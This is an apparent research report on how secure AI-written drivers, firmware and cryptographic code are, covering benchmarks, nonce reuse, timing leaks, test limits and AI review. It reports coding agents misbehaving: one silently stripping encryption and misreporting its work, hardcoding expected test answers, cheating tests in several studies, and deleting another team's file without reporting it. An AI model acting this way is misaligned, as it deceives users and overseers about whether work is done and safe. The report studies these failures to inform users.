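The security consulting firm IOActive gave 730 prompts to each of 27 models and coding tools and used automatic detectors to look for faults in the resulting 19,710 samples (Flood, 2026, *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*). The detectors rated 31.6% fully vulnerable and 52.6% fully secure. C appeared to be one of the safest languages, with faults in only 18.5% of samples, and the report describes memory safety as 100% secure.

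There are good reasons not to rely on this perfect score when using AI to write a driver. It seems to apply only to narrower faults, such as releasing the same memory twice. Flood's own list of common vulnerabilities includes buffer overflows, in which a program uses more memory than it has set aside, in 61.1% of the relevant samples, and integer overflows in 52.8%. The C figure also comes from only 11 prompts.

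The ranking of the models is also odd. StarCoder2, a small model that anyone can run on their own computer, scored 62.8%, higher than GPT-5.4 (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (55.9%) when those two ran without a coding tool. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, also beat Claude Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation is that IOActive's detectors only inspected the code, and no test checked whether it worked. A weak model that leaves out part of a task can score higher because its code has fewer places where a fault could be.

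Flood also had models answer the same prompts five times, with a setting that makes their output more varied. Average scores changed fairly little, but on 13.8% of the individual tests, a model got full marks in one run and none in another. The detectors' limits apply here too, but if the pattern is real, two people who ask the same model for the same program may get different versions, one safe and one vulnerable, and a non-expert user normally sees only one of them.

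### Firmware and embedded C

*Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) reports the most impressive number of the firmware studies but does not measure how often firmware is vulnerable. Abtahi and Azim had models such as GPT-4 write firmware for networking and control tasks. They ran it on FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices, inside QEMU, a program that imitates a computer's hardware. They used fuzzing, static analysis and monitoring of the running code to look for buffer overflows, races, and inputs that overload the device. They sent a report of each fault to the AI model, which tried to repair it, and then they tested the firmware again.

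The headline figure, 92.4%, is the number of vulnerabilities repaired divided by the number the tools identified. It doesn't measure how faulty the firmware was to begin with, since repairing 92 of 100 faults and 920 of 1,000 both give 92%. It also leaves out every fault the tools missed.

The simulated hardware is another limit. It let Abtahi and Azim test timing without a physical device, and they measured a longest running time of 8.6 milliseconds, but a real chip may behave differently. The extra byte that locked the firmware of some Ubuntu laptops caused trouble only on certain flash chips, so a test that simulated a different chip would have missed the problem.

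Abtahi and Azim also summarise two studies from 2024. Engelhardt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on code that controls hardware. Repeated corrections improved the code, but it still had problems handling memory and communicating with attached devices, and the models confused hardware specifications. Dunne and Fischmeister used fuzzing on AI-written networking code for embedded devices and found that it often lacked checks on the boundaries of messages. One would expect these kinds of mistake in a driver. The summary gives no rates for them, and the models are now old.

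Sriram and colleagues present their work as a step towards safer embedded code, but their 5,000 tasks were general exercises such as sorting and text processing, which they acknowledge are a stand-in. The best of the three small models they used, a version of Qwen2.5, failed to produce code that compiled on 27% of tasks, and CodeQL flagged its code on another 28%. Current coding agents are much better at producing code that runs, so these rates are poor estimates for firmware made today. CodeQL most often flagged programs for not checking whether they had read their input successfully. A driver with the equivalent flaw could act on a reading that never arrived from the device.

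### Compared with code that people write

The low scores on Wu's benchmark cannot show that AI models write less secure code than people do. People wrote every vulnerability in the benchmark, so the original developers scored zero on these tasks, while the best AI model scored 25.1%. This comparison is unfair to the developers, because the researchers picked the tasks they had failed.

Experiments comparing the security of code written with and without AI have produced conflicting results. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) contrasts an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code, with one by Sandoval and colleagues that found no significant difference. Sandoval's tasks are closer to low-level code because they involved handling memory directly in C, though the 58 participants were students, according to Shahid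 and colleagues. Asare and colleagues compared code written entirely by AI with code written by developers and found broadly similar security, with small differences between types of vulnerability. These experiments used models that are many generations old, so they provide little evidence about today's agents.

A user who can't program also faces a different choice from the one in these experiments. Without AI, they would have used an existing driver, bought a different device or gone without. It would be useful to compare an AI-written driver that nobody has reviewed with a driver that maintainers have accepted and thousands of people have used, but none of these studies does so.

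Even a reliable average would not show whether a particular driver is safe, because a model can make mistakes in many places in the same driver. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver has twenty places where a serious mistake is possible, and that the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all twenty right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Nobody has measured the true numbers for AI-written drivers, and mistakes are probably not independent, since a model that misunderstands one rule about locks may break it everywhere.

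The rates also give a fault in a photo viewer the same weight as one in the kernel, even though a kernel fault can crash the whole machine. They count only faults that an attacker could exploit. The Ubuntu driver locked people's laptops with no attacker involved, so a driver like it could pass every security test in these benchmarks.

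## What goes wrong when AI writes cryptographic code?

Researchers most often find faults in how AI-written cryptographic code uses a cipher, rather than in the cipher's arithmetic. The program may keep its key in the source code, fail to check whether someone has altered a message, or reuse a nonce, a number that it should use only once with a given key.

Most programs that use a cipher call a library that specialists wrote and give it a key, a nonce and a message. Code that implements the cipher's arithmetic itself carries a further danger, because the time it takes to run can reveal the key. Nearly all the measurements of AI models cover programs that use a library's cipher. The evidence on writing ciphers comes from code by human experts, so applying it to AI-written ciphers is an inference. Any conclusion about encryption inside firmware is also an inference, because the AI studies looked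 at ordinary Python and Rust programs.

### How a repeated nonce leaks messages

Two widely used ciphers, AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, turn the key and the nonce into a long run of random-looking bytes called the key stream. The program then combines the key stream with the message by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. A second XOR with the same key stream restores the message.

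The same key and nonce always produce the same key stream. Suppose the stream's first byte is 5A in hexadecimal, and a program encrypts the letters A (41) and B (42) as separate messages without changing the nonce.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 41 | 42 |
| Key stream | 5A | 5A |
| Ciphertext | 1B | 18 |

The XOR of the two ciphertexts, 1B and 18, is 03. The XOR of the two messages, 41 and 42, is also 03, because the key stream cancels out. Anyone who sees both ciphertexts can therefore learn how the messages differ without having the key, and can work out one message if they know the other.

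Both messages still decrypt correctly, since 1B XOR 5A is 41 and 18 XOR 5A is 42. A user who encrypts two diary entries and opens them again sees both intact. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce can also let an attacker forge messages that the program accepts as genuine.

### Encryption programs in Rust

In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for 240 programs in Rust, a language with unusually strict automatic checks. Each program had to encrypt and decrypt using a ready-made library for one of the two ciphers above, so the study tested the models' use of existing cipher code. Rust checks that a nonce is the right length, but it doesn't check whether the program has used that nonce before.

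Only 56 of the programs (23.3%) compiled. The researchers attributed 41.3% of the failures to calls to library functions that don't exist. That figure may be too high, because one of their examples, a function called generate_nonce, also appears in their own advice to the models and in a program that compiled. Some of the failed programs may only have lacked a line that makes the function available. All three models are now old, and unlike a coding agent, they could not compile their code and try again.

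The 56 programs that compiled matter more, since a user could have run them. The researchers' own specialised checker flagged 32 of them (57%). All 32 had the same medium-severity fault. They stop abruptly when decryption fails, so an attacker who can send them a damaged message can shut them down. Only two also had critical faults that could expose messages. One repeated a nonce, and the other used the key "an example very very secret key". With so few cases, the true rate of such critical faults could be from 1% to 12%.

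The program with the repeated nonce came from a prompt that first asked the model to state the cipher's most critical security requirement and explain how to generate nonces securely. The program generated a good random nonce but then used it for two messages.

CodeQL, the general static analysis tool that several of the earlier studies relied on, found neither of these faults. It raised two alerts, both false, about a program that filled a block of memory with zeros and immediately overwrote them with random numbers. A non-expert relying on CodeQL would have been warned about a good nonce but not about the repeated one. The specialised checker did better, but it missed four of 18 known faults in a separate test.

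The effective sample is also smaller than 240, because many of the programs are probably near copies of each other. The researchers requested ten programs from each prompt and set the models to vary their answers as little as possible.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programming tasks, such as encrypting and storing a message, and worded each one in three ways. The insecure version contained bad advice, such as turning off a security check for compatibility. The neutral version asked for production-ready code without mentioning security. The secure version spelled out good practice and ruled out known mistakes. Seven models each wrote five Python programs for every prompt. Most tasks involved using existing cryptographic functions, not writing new ones.

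The table gives the share of programs with at least one fault.

| Model | Secure prompt | Neutral prompt | Insecure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 51.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 72.8% | 71.3% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 73.3% | 76.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.7% | 73.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 85.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
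| All seven | 71.7% | 74.2% | 76.9% |

Asking for secure code lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 percentage points. The secure prompts often prevented the mistake they named, but other faults remained. A model told to use a fresh nonce might do so and still leave out the check that detects tampering. The secure prompts also contained knowledge that non-expert users don't have, such as the need for a unique nonce.

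This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that adding one general sentence about security to the prompt nearly doubled how often GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that was both working and secure. The two studies used different models, but they also counted faults differently. Wu's team tested each program for one vulnerability, while Manolov's team looked for 58 types of fault in every program. If a prompt removes one fault and leaves another, the program can pass Wu's test but still count as faulty in CIPHER. So adding the sentence doesn't guarantee that the code is free of other faults.

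The comparison between prompts is probably more reliable than the rates. GPT-4o judged the programs, and about 86% of the 210 verdicts that people checked were right. Some of the 58 types are also fairly mild, such as making it hard to switch to a newer signature method later. As in IOActive's tests, a small model did surprisingly well. Qwen2.5 Coder had the lowest rate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest. CIPHER doesn't measure whether the programs worked either, although its judge counted some omissions as faults.

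All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little evidence on how well newer ones handle keys and nonces. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6, and tests for four types of fault, including the use of an insecure cryptographic algorithm. But a program can use a secure algorithm and still repeat a nonce, so a good result on that test would not show that a model writes secure cryptographic code. Veracode's overall pass rate also combines cryptography with faults in databases, web pages and logs.

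### A messaging app that lost its encryption

In *Bad Vibes*, the British campaign group Privacy International describes its four trials of AI coding tools. An experienced developer used the tools to build a messaging server, a messaging app and a health app, and a novice used them to build a website. Four projects are too few to estimate how often cryptographic faults occur, but they show how such faults can arise over a long exchange with a coding agent. The Rust study and CIPHER could not show this because they used single requests.

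The messaging app was meant to look like MSN Messenger and to use Matrix, a public standard that lets different apps exchange messages. The first version sent everything unencrypted. When the developer asked for end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo, the agent invented its own method instead of using the one Matrix requires, so only people with the same app could read the encrypted messages. Privacy International suspected that the invented method had other weaknesses but did not test it. No other AI study here comes closer to showing an AI model designing its own encryption.

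The developer told the agent to use the Matrix method. The agent chose Olm, an encryption library that Matrix had retired in 2024. When the developer objected to this and other problems, the agent began to remove the encryption altogether instead of correcting them. It didn't mention this and also gave inaccurate accounts of its work. The app kept sending and receiving messages as before.

After much more prompting, the agent started to add Olm's replacement, Vodozemac, but never finished. The only encrypted messages the app ever sent used the home-made scheme.

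The developer could follow all this by reading the code. A non-expert would probably have tested the app by sending a friend a message, which would arrive with or without encryption. Removing the encryption may even have looked like progress if it also removed error messages the encryption had caused.

The server should have created its cryptographic keys once, at random, and saved them. Instead, it saved nothing permanently and produced the same keys each time it started, so every installed copy would have had identical keys. An owner with only one copy would have had nothing to compare it with. When the developer asked for tests, the agent wrote the expected answers into the code so that the code would pass.

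The health app, which recorded medicines, blood pressure and anxiety scores, was simpler, and its login and registration worked. But it stored passwords without a salt, random data that makes two users' records differ even if they chose the same password. Without a salt, a thief who steals the database can crack many passwords much more easily. The app also let administrators see combined data about its users by default.

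Privacy International doesn't report a cryptographic fault in the novice's site for reviewing hiking trails, but the novice found the agent's explanations either vague or full of jargon. The agent was also reluctant to admit mistakes, even when asked directly. A non-expert therefore can't count on learning about a missing protection by asking the agent that left it out.

### Programmers make these mistakes too

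Two popular libraries have for years led programmers to repeat nonces, according to *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography*, an article by the US security company Trail of Bits. The libraries, aes-js and pyaes, let JavaScript and Python programs encrypt with AES. In one common mode, the program should supply a fresh nonce, which the libraries call an initialisation vector. If the programmer leaves it out, both libraries use the same fixed value every time. The instructions for pyaes include an example that omits the nonce.

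GitHub estimates that more than 700,000 projects include aes-js, directly or through other software, and nearly 23,000 include pyaes. Many of these are probably safe because they supply their own nonce or use another mode. Trail of Bits found that many of the affected programs were abandoned or had worse problems.

One important exception was strongMan, a tool for managing VPN connections. It used pyaes with the fixed value to encrypt its users' private keys, so anyone who obtained a user's database could have impersonated the people whose certificates it held. Its maintainer, Tobias Brunner, responded quickly by replacing the library, adding a check for tampering, and writing tools to convert existing databases. The conversion was necessary because fixing the program doesn't protect data that the old version already encrypted.

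The developer of the two libraries took a different view. In reply to a complaint in 2022, he wrote that people must understand AES to use it properly, and he kept the fixed value. His answer is little help to non-expert users, who may not know that their program contains AES. Wu and colleagues found that models often reproduce vulnerable code from memory. A model could well copy the published pyaes example this way, but none of these studies tested for that.

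Mistakes of this kind are also common in human code. Elsayed and colleagues cite a study of 11,748 Android apps, 88% of which misused at least one cryptographic function. That is higher than the 74% in CIPHER for neutral prompts, but whole apps offer more chances for error than short programs, and the two studies counted different faults. Specialists who write cryptographic libraries make mistakes too. Anthropic reports that the flaws its Claude model found in several major cryptographic libraries came from programmers' mistakes. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven bugs that an AI auditor found in an experimental library from the internet company Cloudflare.

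### When the running time gives away the key

In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that careful timing of some cryptographic programs could reveal their secret keys, as *DALC-CT* (2026) recounts. The usual defence is constant-time code, whose running time and memory access do not depend on secret data. Such code is very hard to write because programmers have to give up many of their normal habits.

Suppose a cipher must return 41 or 42, depending on a secret bit. The natural way to write this is "if the bit is 1, return 41, otherwise return 42". The processor then takes one of two paths, and an attacker who can tell the paths apart by their timing learns the bit.

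The constant-time version processes both numbers and carries out the same steps whatever the secret bit is. It first turns the bit into a mask, which is FF (all ones) if the bit is 1 and 00 (all zeros) if it is 0. It then combines 41 with the mask using AND, which keeps the number if the mask is all ones and turns it into 00 if the mask is all zeros. It does the same to 42 with the opposite mask and merges the two results. A secret bit of 1 gives 41 and 00, which merge into 41, and a secret bit of 0 gives 00 and 42, which merge into 42.

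A compiler can undo this when it turns source code into instructions for the processor. It may rearrange the code to make it faster as long as the results stay the same, and running time doesn't count as a result. One step in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, reduces the mask arithmetic to a simple choice between two values. A later step may turn that choice back into two paths, so that the compiled program is no longer constant-time even though the source code is.

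*Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in eight well-known cryptographic libraries, all written by people. The researchers compiled the libraries for six types of processor with many versions of the compilers LLVM and GCC, then ran each program with different keys and compared the instructions it executed and the memory addresses it used. Of the 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% executed different instructions depending on a secret, and 6.4% used different memory addresses. The affected libraries included HACL*, whose source code has a formal proof. The researchers did not try to establish which of these leaks an attacker could use, and some may be harmless.

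Compilers caused leaks more often on less popular processor types such as MIPS and RISC-V. Some routers and other small devices use these processors, so firmware may be more exposed than desktop software, although the study did not test firmware. Newer compilers tended to cause more leaks than older ones. Turning off compiler optimisations reduced the number of leaks but did not eliminate them.

Small, harmless-looking changes to the source code also caused leaks. One piece of mask arithmetic did not leak under any compiler in the study until the researchers made edits such as moving it into its own function. A coding agent that tidies up a working cipher could easily make such an edit. None of these studies measured how often AI-written ciphers run in constant time, and CIPHER's judge, which only read the code, could not have detected a leak that the compiler introduced.

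### A remedy in the compiler

In August 2025 Trail of Bits proposed adding a function called __builtin_ct_select to LLVM's C compiler, Clang, for programmers to use in place of the mask arithmetic. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* explains that the compiler carries the function through every stage without rearranging it. The compiler finally replaces it with a processor instruction that takes the same time whichever value it selects, or with protected mask arithmetic if the processor has no such instruction. In early tests at ETH Zurich, where Schneider's team works, the protection survived at every optimisation level.

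The proposal, Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support*, covers only leaks through branching. The function does not prevent leaks through the processor's memory cache, and it can't make division take the same time for all numbers. It was also slow to reach programmers. LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) shows that it was still a proposed change on 22 May 2026, with its own test failing. LLVM's list of changes to its intermediate code for version 23, from August 2026, does not include it, so that release probably lacked it.

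In the discussion of the proposal, the maintainer of PuTTY, a program for secure remote logins, pointed out that leaks also arise when a programmer writes variable-time code by accident. Trail of Bits' new function doesn't prevent that. The maintainer would prefer to mark data as secret and have the compiler reject any code that handles it unsafely. An AI model would have to use Trail of Bits' function everywhere it's needed, and a non-expert user couldn't tell if the model had missed a place.

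Even specialists seldom use the tools that check for constant-time code. Zhang and Barthe's *CT-LLVM* cites a survey of 27 cryptographic libraries and 49 such tools, which found that the developers of 15 libraries used only five of the tools between them. Many are difficult to install, and most require the user to choose which function to examine and say which data is secret. Zhang and Barthe's own tool checks a whole library automatically and found new faults in the nine libraries they examined. They also found that some fixes for earlier timing leaks had introduced new ones.

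A non-expert can run their tool more easily than they can interpret its output. The tool treats every input to a function as if it were secret and reports the ones that affect timing or memory access. The user then has to decide which of those inputs are secret. That may be obvious for a password, but most of the values inside a cipher are intermediate results, and the user has to understand how the cipher works to decide which of them an attacker must not learn.

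## Why can code pass its tests and still be unsafe?

A non-expert user usually judges low-level code by whether it works. If the network connects or the encrypted diary decrypts, the code seems correct, and each further day without trouble seems to confirm it. For example, the FreeBSD user who got his graphics card working in a virtual machine treated repeated success on his own computer as validation. But working code can still be insecure. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the best model produced working code in 91% of tasks, but code that was also secure in only 25%.

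### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a driver has the same chance p of failing each time it is used, regardless of earlier results. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long run without a failure is unlikely, and by convention statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

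After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the operating system calls the driver 10,000 times a day, that rate would mean ten failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes 30,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one a year takes about 11 million. Someone who tries a new device 50 times by hand without a failure can rule out only failure rates above roughly 6%.

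Most AI-written drivers fail several times before they work. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping a failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count after the repair. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the probability of failure rises to about 4.7/n.

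The simple calculation also assumes that nobody shaped the software to fit the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the case where developers have already adjusted a system to pass it. A coding agent does much the same when it revises its code until a set of tests passes, so passing them is weak evidence about how the code handles any other input.

It is also doubtful that the tests are independent, since copying the same file to the same disk 3,000 times may provide little more evidence than copying it once. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked through the example of a nuclear power plant safety system. They found that assuming independence can make the estimate extremely optimistic, because software can be very likely to get through long testing without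 a failure even when its failure rate is unacceptably high.

### Inputs, hardware and timing that the trials missed

The bound applies only when real use resembles the tests. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), testers have to generate each case with the same probability it has in real operation. They can't do that for attacks, because an attacker picks whichever input does the most harm.

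Suppose a driver reads a two-byte length at the start of each message and mishandles exactly one of the 65,536 possible lengths. A tester who tries 3,000 random lengths has about a 95% chance of missing the fault. In ordinary use the driver might fail once in 65,536 messages, but an attacker who knows the bad length can make it fail on every message.

Hardware can cause the same problem without an attacker. A user may never have tried the driver with a different version of the chip, or while the computer was waking from sleep. If the trials never reached a state, n is zero for that state, and the trials put no bound on how often the driver fails there. The Ubuntu driver had this kind of fault, which appeared only with certain flash chips.

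Timing is even harder to test, because a user can't see it or easily control it. Suppose a driver has an unprotected step that lasts 100 nanoseconds and goes wrong only if an interrupt arrives during it. With 1,000 interrupts a second at random moments, the driver would fail about once in 10,000 uses, so 3,000 trials would have about a 74% chance of producing no failures. On a busy server with ten times as many interrupts, it would fail ten times as often. These numbers are illustrative, and they make testing look more effective than it is because they assume that every failure is visible.

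### Faults that the output does not show

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two programs receive a hostile file name. Both return nothing and exit normally, but one rejected the name while the other tried to open the file and failed. A test that compares only outputs can't distinguish the programs, even when it uses the hostile input. That requires a record of what each program did while it ran. Similarly, a driver could read memory it shouldn't and then discard the result without changing its output.

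In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the CWEval exercises. Of the programs that passed the functional tests, 29.2% failed the security tests. They also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempt 48 of the exercises five separate times each, and told it to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. For six exercises, the code was insecure in all five attempts, so more checking of the same kind would probably not have helped. Telling the agent to make its code secure as well raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2%, but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%.

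### When the agent writes the tests

A non-expert who asks for a new driver rarely has tests to supply, so the coding agent writes its own. Patir's team studied this situation using 307 programming tasks. Each agent received a description of a program and an empty folder, wrote the code, and tested it with its own scripts. In the runs the researchers examined, the agent submitted the code once those scripts passed. The researchers then ran hidden functional and security tests on the submitted code.

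| Agent and language | Passed all functional tests | Passed all functional and security tests | Working programs that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Python | 46.7% | 24.3% | 48% |
| OpenHands, Python | 27.3% | 9.5% | 65% |
| Claude Code, Python | 21.7% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Codex, C++ | 15.1% | 8.9% | 41% |
| OpenHands, C++ | 12.9% | 5.0% | 61% |
| Claude Code, C++ | 4.3% | 1.6% | 63% |

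The last column, calculated from the other two, is the one that matters to a user who has a working program. For Claude Code in C++, however, it covers only about 13 programs.

The functional rates make the agents look worse than they are. In a sample of functional failures, 14 of 15 involved the form of the answer, such as an extra wrapper around the right result, and the description often didn't specify that form. Missing software on the test machine also caused some of the C++ failures. The security failures are more informative. In nine of the ten input-checking failures the researchers examined, the code contained an incomplete check. An agent can write a check for one hostile input and then a test that uses the same input. The test will pass, but any hostile inputs the agent overlooked will be missing from both the check and the test.

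Codex and OpenHands both ran GPT-5.4, but Codex did far better, so the software around a model matters too. OpenHands spent more than half its actions on chores such as searching the empty folder for project files. Patir and colleagues do not extend their findings to projects that already have tests, where agents get better feedback. A driver adapted from Linux might come with tests, but one for an unsupported device would not. The benchmark barely covers memory faults in C++ and includes no drivers, so its relevance to drivers is an inference.

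One remedy is to have a different agent write the tests. In Al Mamun and Uddin's system, a testing agent writes them from the program's description before any code exists, and the coding agent sees only reports of what failed. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, repairs based on these reports raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 89.4% to 92.1%. Across five models, the repairs made 71 programs both working and secure, but 66 of those had not worked before. The other five already worked and needed only a security fix.

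The repairs also spoiled 11 good programs, usually because the new tests were wrong. One security test required ten bytes of content from a five-byte block of memory, and the direct way to pass it is to read past the end of the block. Another test required a folder's listing to include the folder's own name, so the coding agent added a made-up line to the listing. In both cases, a non-expert would have seen a failing test start to pass.

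### When the security tests are wrong

Professional benchmarks contain such mistakes too. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave Claude Code a list of security requirements before it wrote each of 59 Python programs from the DualGauge benchmark. The number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. Farinha then looked at why individual programs had passed or failed.

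Some of the passes were false. In two tasks, the code never ran under the test, and the AI model judging the results passed every security test just from reading the code. One task asked for a password record with a fixed salt, which defeats the purpose of a salt, and the code passed all its security tests. In another task, the test supplied an enormous number to see whether the program would set a limit. The version written without the requirements set no limit and ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds, but the AI judge passed it.

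Other programs failed functional tests because they were stricter than the tests allowed. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed every security test, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha traced the failure in seven of those 17 to a protection that the test was not written to handle. On a second benchmark, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, so it rejected the functional test's password, "pass1".

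These false failures may be the greater danger for a non-expert. A failed test looks like a fault in the code, and the obvious response is to ask the agent to make the test pass, which may remove the protection. Farinha built the tool that supplies the requirements and was the only person to classify the failures, so the counts are rough. The examples, such as the five-character password, are easy to follow and don't depend on the sample size.

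### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Privacy International's agent did this by writing the expected answers into the code. An agent could also edit the test files.

In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming tasks in which both tricks were easy. Hiding some tests from the agents improved detection surprisingly little, while an AI judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Efroni is less confident in judges and warns that both people and AI models can be unreliable at spotting cheating.

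In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are averages over 25 scenarios and are fairly imprecise. The true rate for Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But this imprecision is much too small to explain the differences between the best and worst models.

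The scenarios cover more than tests of code. Faisal lists tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent freeing up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The 0.8% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore not the share of code tests it fakes. The tracker does show that how far a user can trust an agent's report of success depends greatly on the model. Even an honest agent's code may be unsafe, though, since the incomplete checks in DualGauge involved no cheating.

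An experiment closer to code tests found much more cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied about 20,000 agents running six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The instruction probably explains much of why these rates are higher than Gray Swan's. A non-expert who tells an agent to keep going until the tests pass gives a similar instruction. Cheating may also spread if they have several agents share a project, as Varankin did for his Wi-Fi driver. Both points are inferences, because neither study tested drivers.

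### What better tests add

Several established methods find faults that ordinary use misses. No study discussed here measured how many faults these methods leave in AI-written drivers, firmware or ciphers, so their value for such code is inferred from how they work.

Fuzzing can try far more inputs than a person can. A million random messages would include each of the 65,536 lengths in the earlier example about 15 times. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep and vary the inputs that reach somewhere new. They still have difficulty reaching code that runs only if a message contains one particular four-byte value, since there are more than four billion possible values. A driver also takes input from its device, so fuzzing it requires a simulated device that can send bad data. If a billion inputs cause no failures, the 3/n bound on the failure rate is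 tiny, but it applies only to the fuzzer's own mixture of inputs, and an attacker can choose an input outside that mixture.

Fuzzers generally detect only crashes, hangs and explicit error reports, so testers often combine them with a memory checker. This tool records which bytes the program may currently use and checks every access against that list. The Linux kernel's memory checker, KASAN, can catch a driver writing one byte too far even when the stray byte does no visible harm. It also reports the kind of fault, so a non-expert can at least recognise that something is wrong. A run with no reports does not prove that the code is safe, because the checker examines only code that the tests actually run and can miss a stray access that lands in another block of valid memory. It also doesn't check what a device writes to memory directly, so it would not have shown whether the passthrough code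 confined the graphics card.

For cryptographic code, standards bodies publish test vectors, which are sets of inputs with the correct outputs. A typical vector gives a key, a nonce, a message and the ciphertext that a correct cipher must produce. Almost any arithmetic mistake in a cipher such as AES scrambles the result, so a few vectors catch most of these mistakes. Test vectors are among the best checks open to a non-expert, since comparing the outputs takes no knowledge of cryptography. Some public collections, including Project Wycheproof, add altered messages that a program must reject.

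But each vector supplies its own nonce, so a program can pass them all and then use the same nonce for every message. Vectors also don't test where the program stores its key or whether its running time depends on the key. In the large-number arithmetic behind digital signatures, some mistakes affect so few inputs that the published vectors may not include any of them. And because the answers are public, an agent can cheat by copying them into the code. Decrypting a fresh message with an established program that uses the same standard avoids that problem, and would have immediately exposed the messaging app's home-made encryption.

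Trials on real hardware reveal mistaken assumptions about the device, such as expecting a register to behave as the manual describes when it doesn't. They are the only direct evidence that a driver works with a particular chip. But each trial covers one device with one version of its firmware, and a bad write can ruin the device.

Simulated hardware can trigger an error on demand that a real device shows once a year. But if the coding agent wrote both the driver and the simulation, both may contain the same mistake about how a register works, and the test will pass anyway.

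## Can another AI model review the code for the user?

A second AI model can review low-level code for a non-expert, and it often finds real faults that tests miss. It also misses some faults and reports others that don't exist, and the user can't tell which reports are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experts who used AI to review code that people wrote. No study discussed here measured AI review of AI-written drivers, firmware or ciphers for someone who can't check the results, so its value to a non-expert can only be inferred.

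### Faults that experts had missed

The security firm zkSecurity used AI to audit CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. Chaliasos and Pham report seven confirmed bugs, all of which Cloudflare has fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 found five, GPT-5.3 found one, and zkSecurity's own AI auditor, zkao, found the other. The firm sells zkao, so it has an interest in impressive results, but Cloudflare assessed the bugs itself.

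Ordinary tests would probably have missed the bug that zkao found. CIRCL can encrypt a message so that only people who meet two conditions can read it, such as working in a certain country and a certain department. It does this by splitting a secret number into two parts that add up to it. For a secret of 10, the parts might be 7 and 3. The faulty code made them 10 and 0. These still added up to 10, so everyone entitled to read a message still could, but one part alone was now enough. Cloudflare rated the bug critical, and the fix took one line. Chaliasos and Pham think many AI models would notice the odd line but dismiss it as untidy code.

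Models found the other six bugs using instructions that zkSecurity's experts had written and maintained. A non-expert would not have these instructions. People at the firm also checked every finding before reporting it. Later parts of the series, *AI meets Cryptography* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), cover four bugs in a library for shared digital signatures and a critical bug in OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly.

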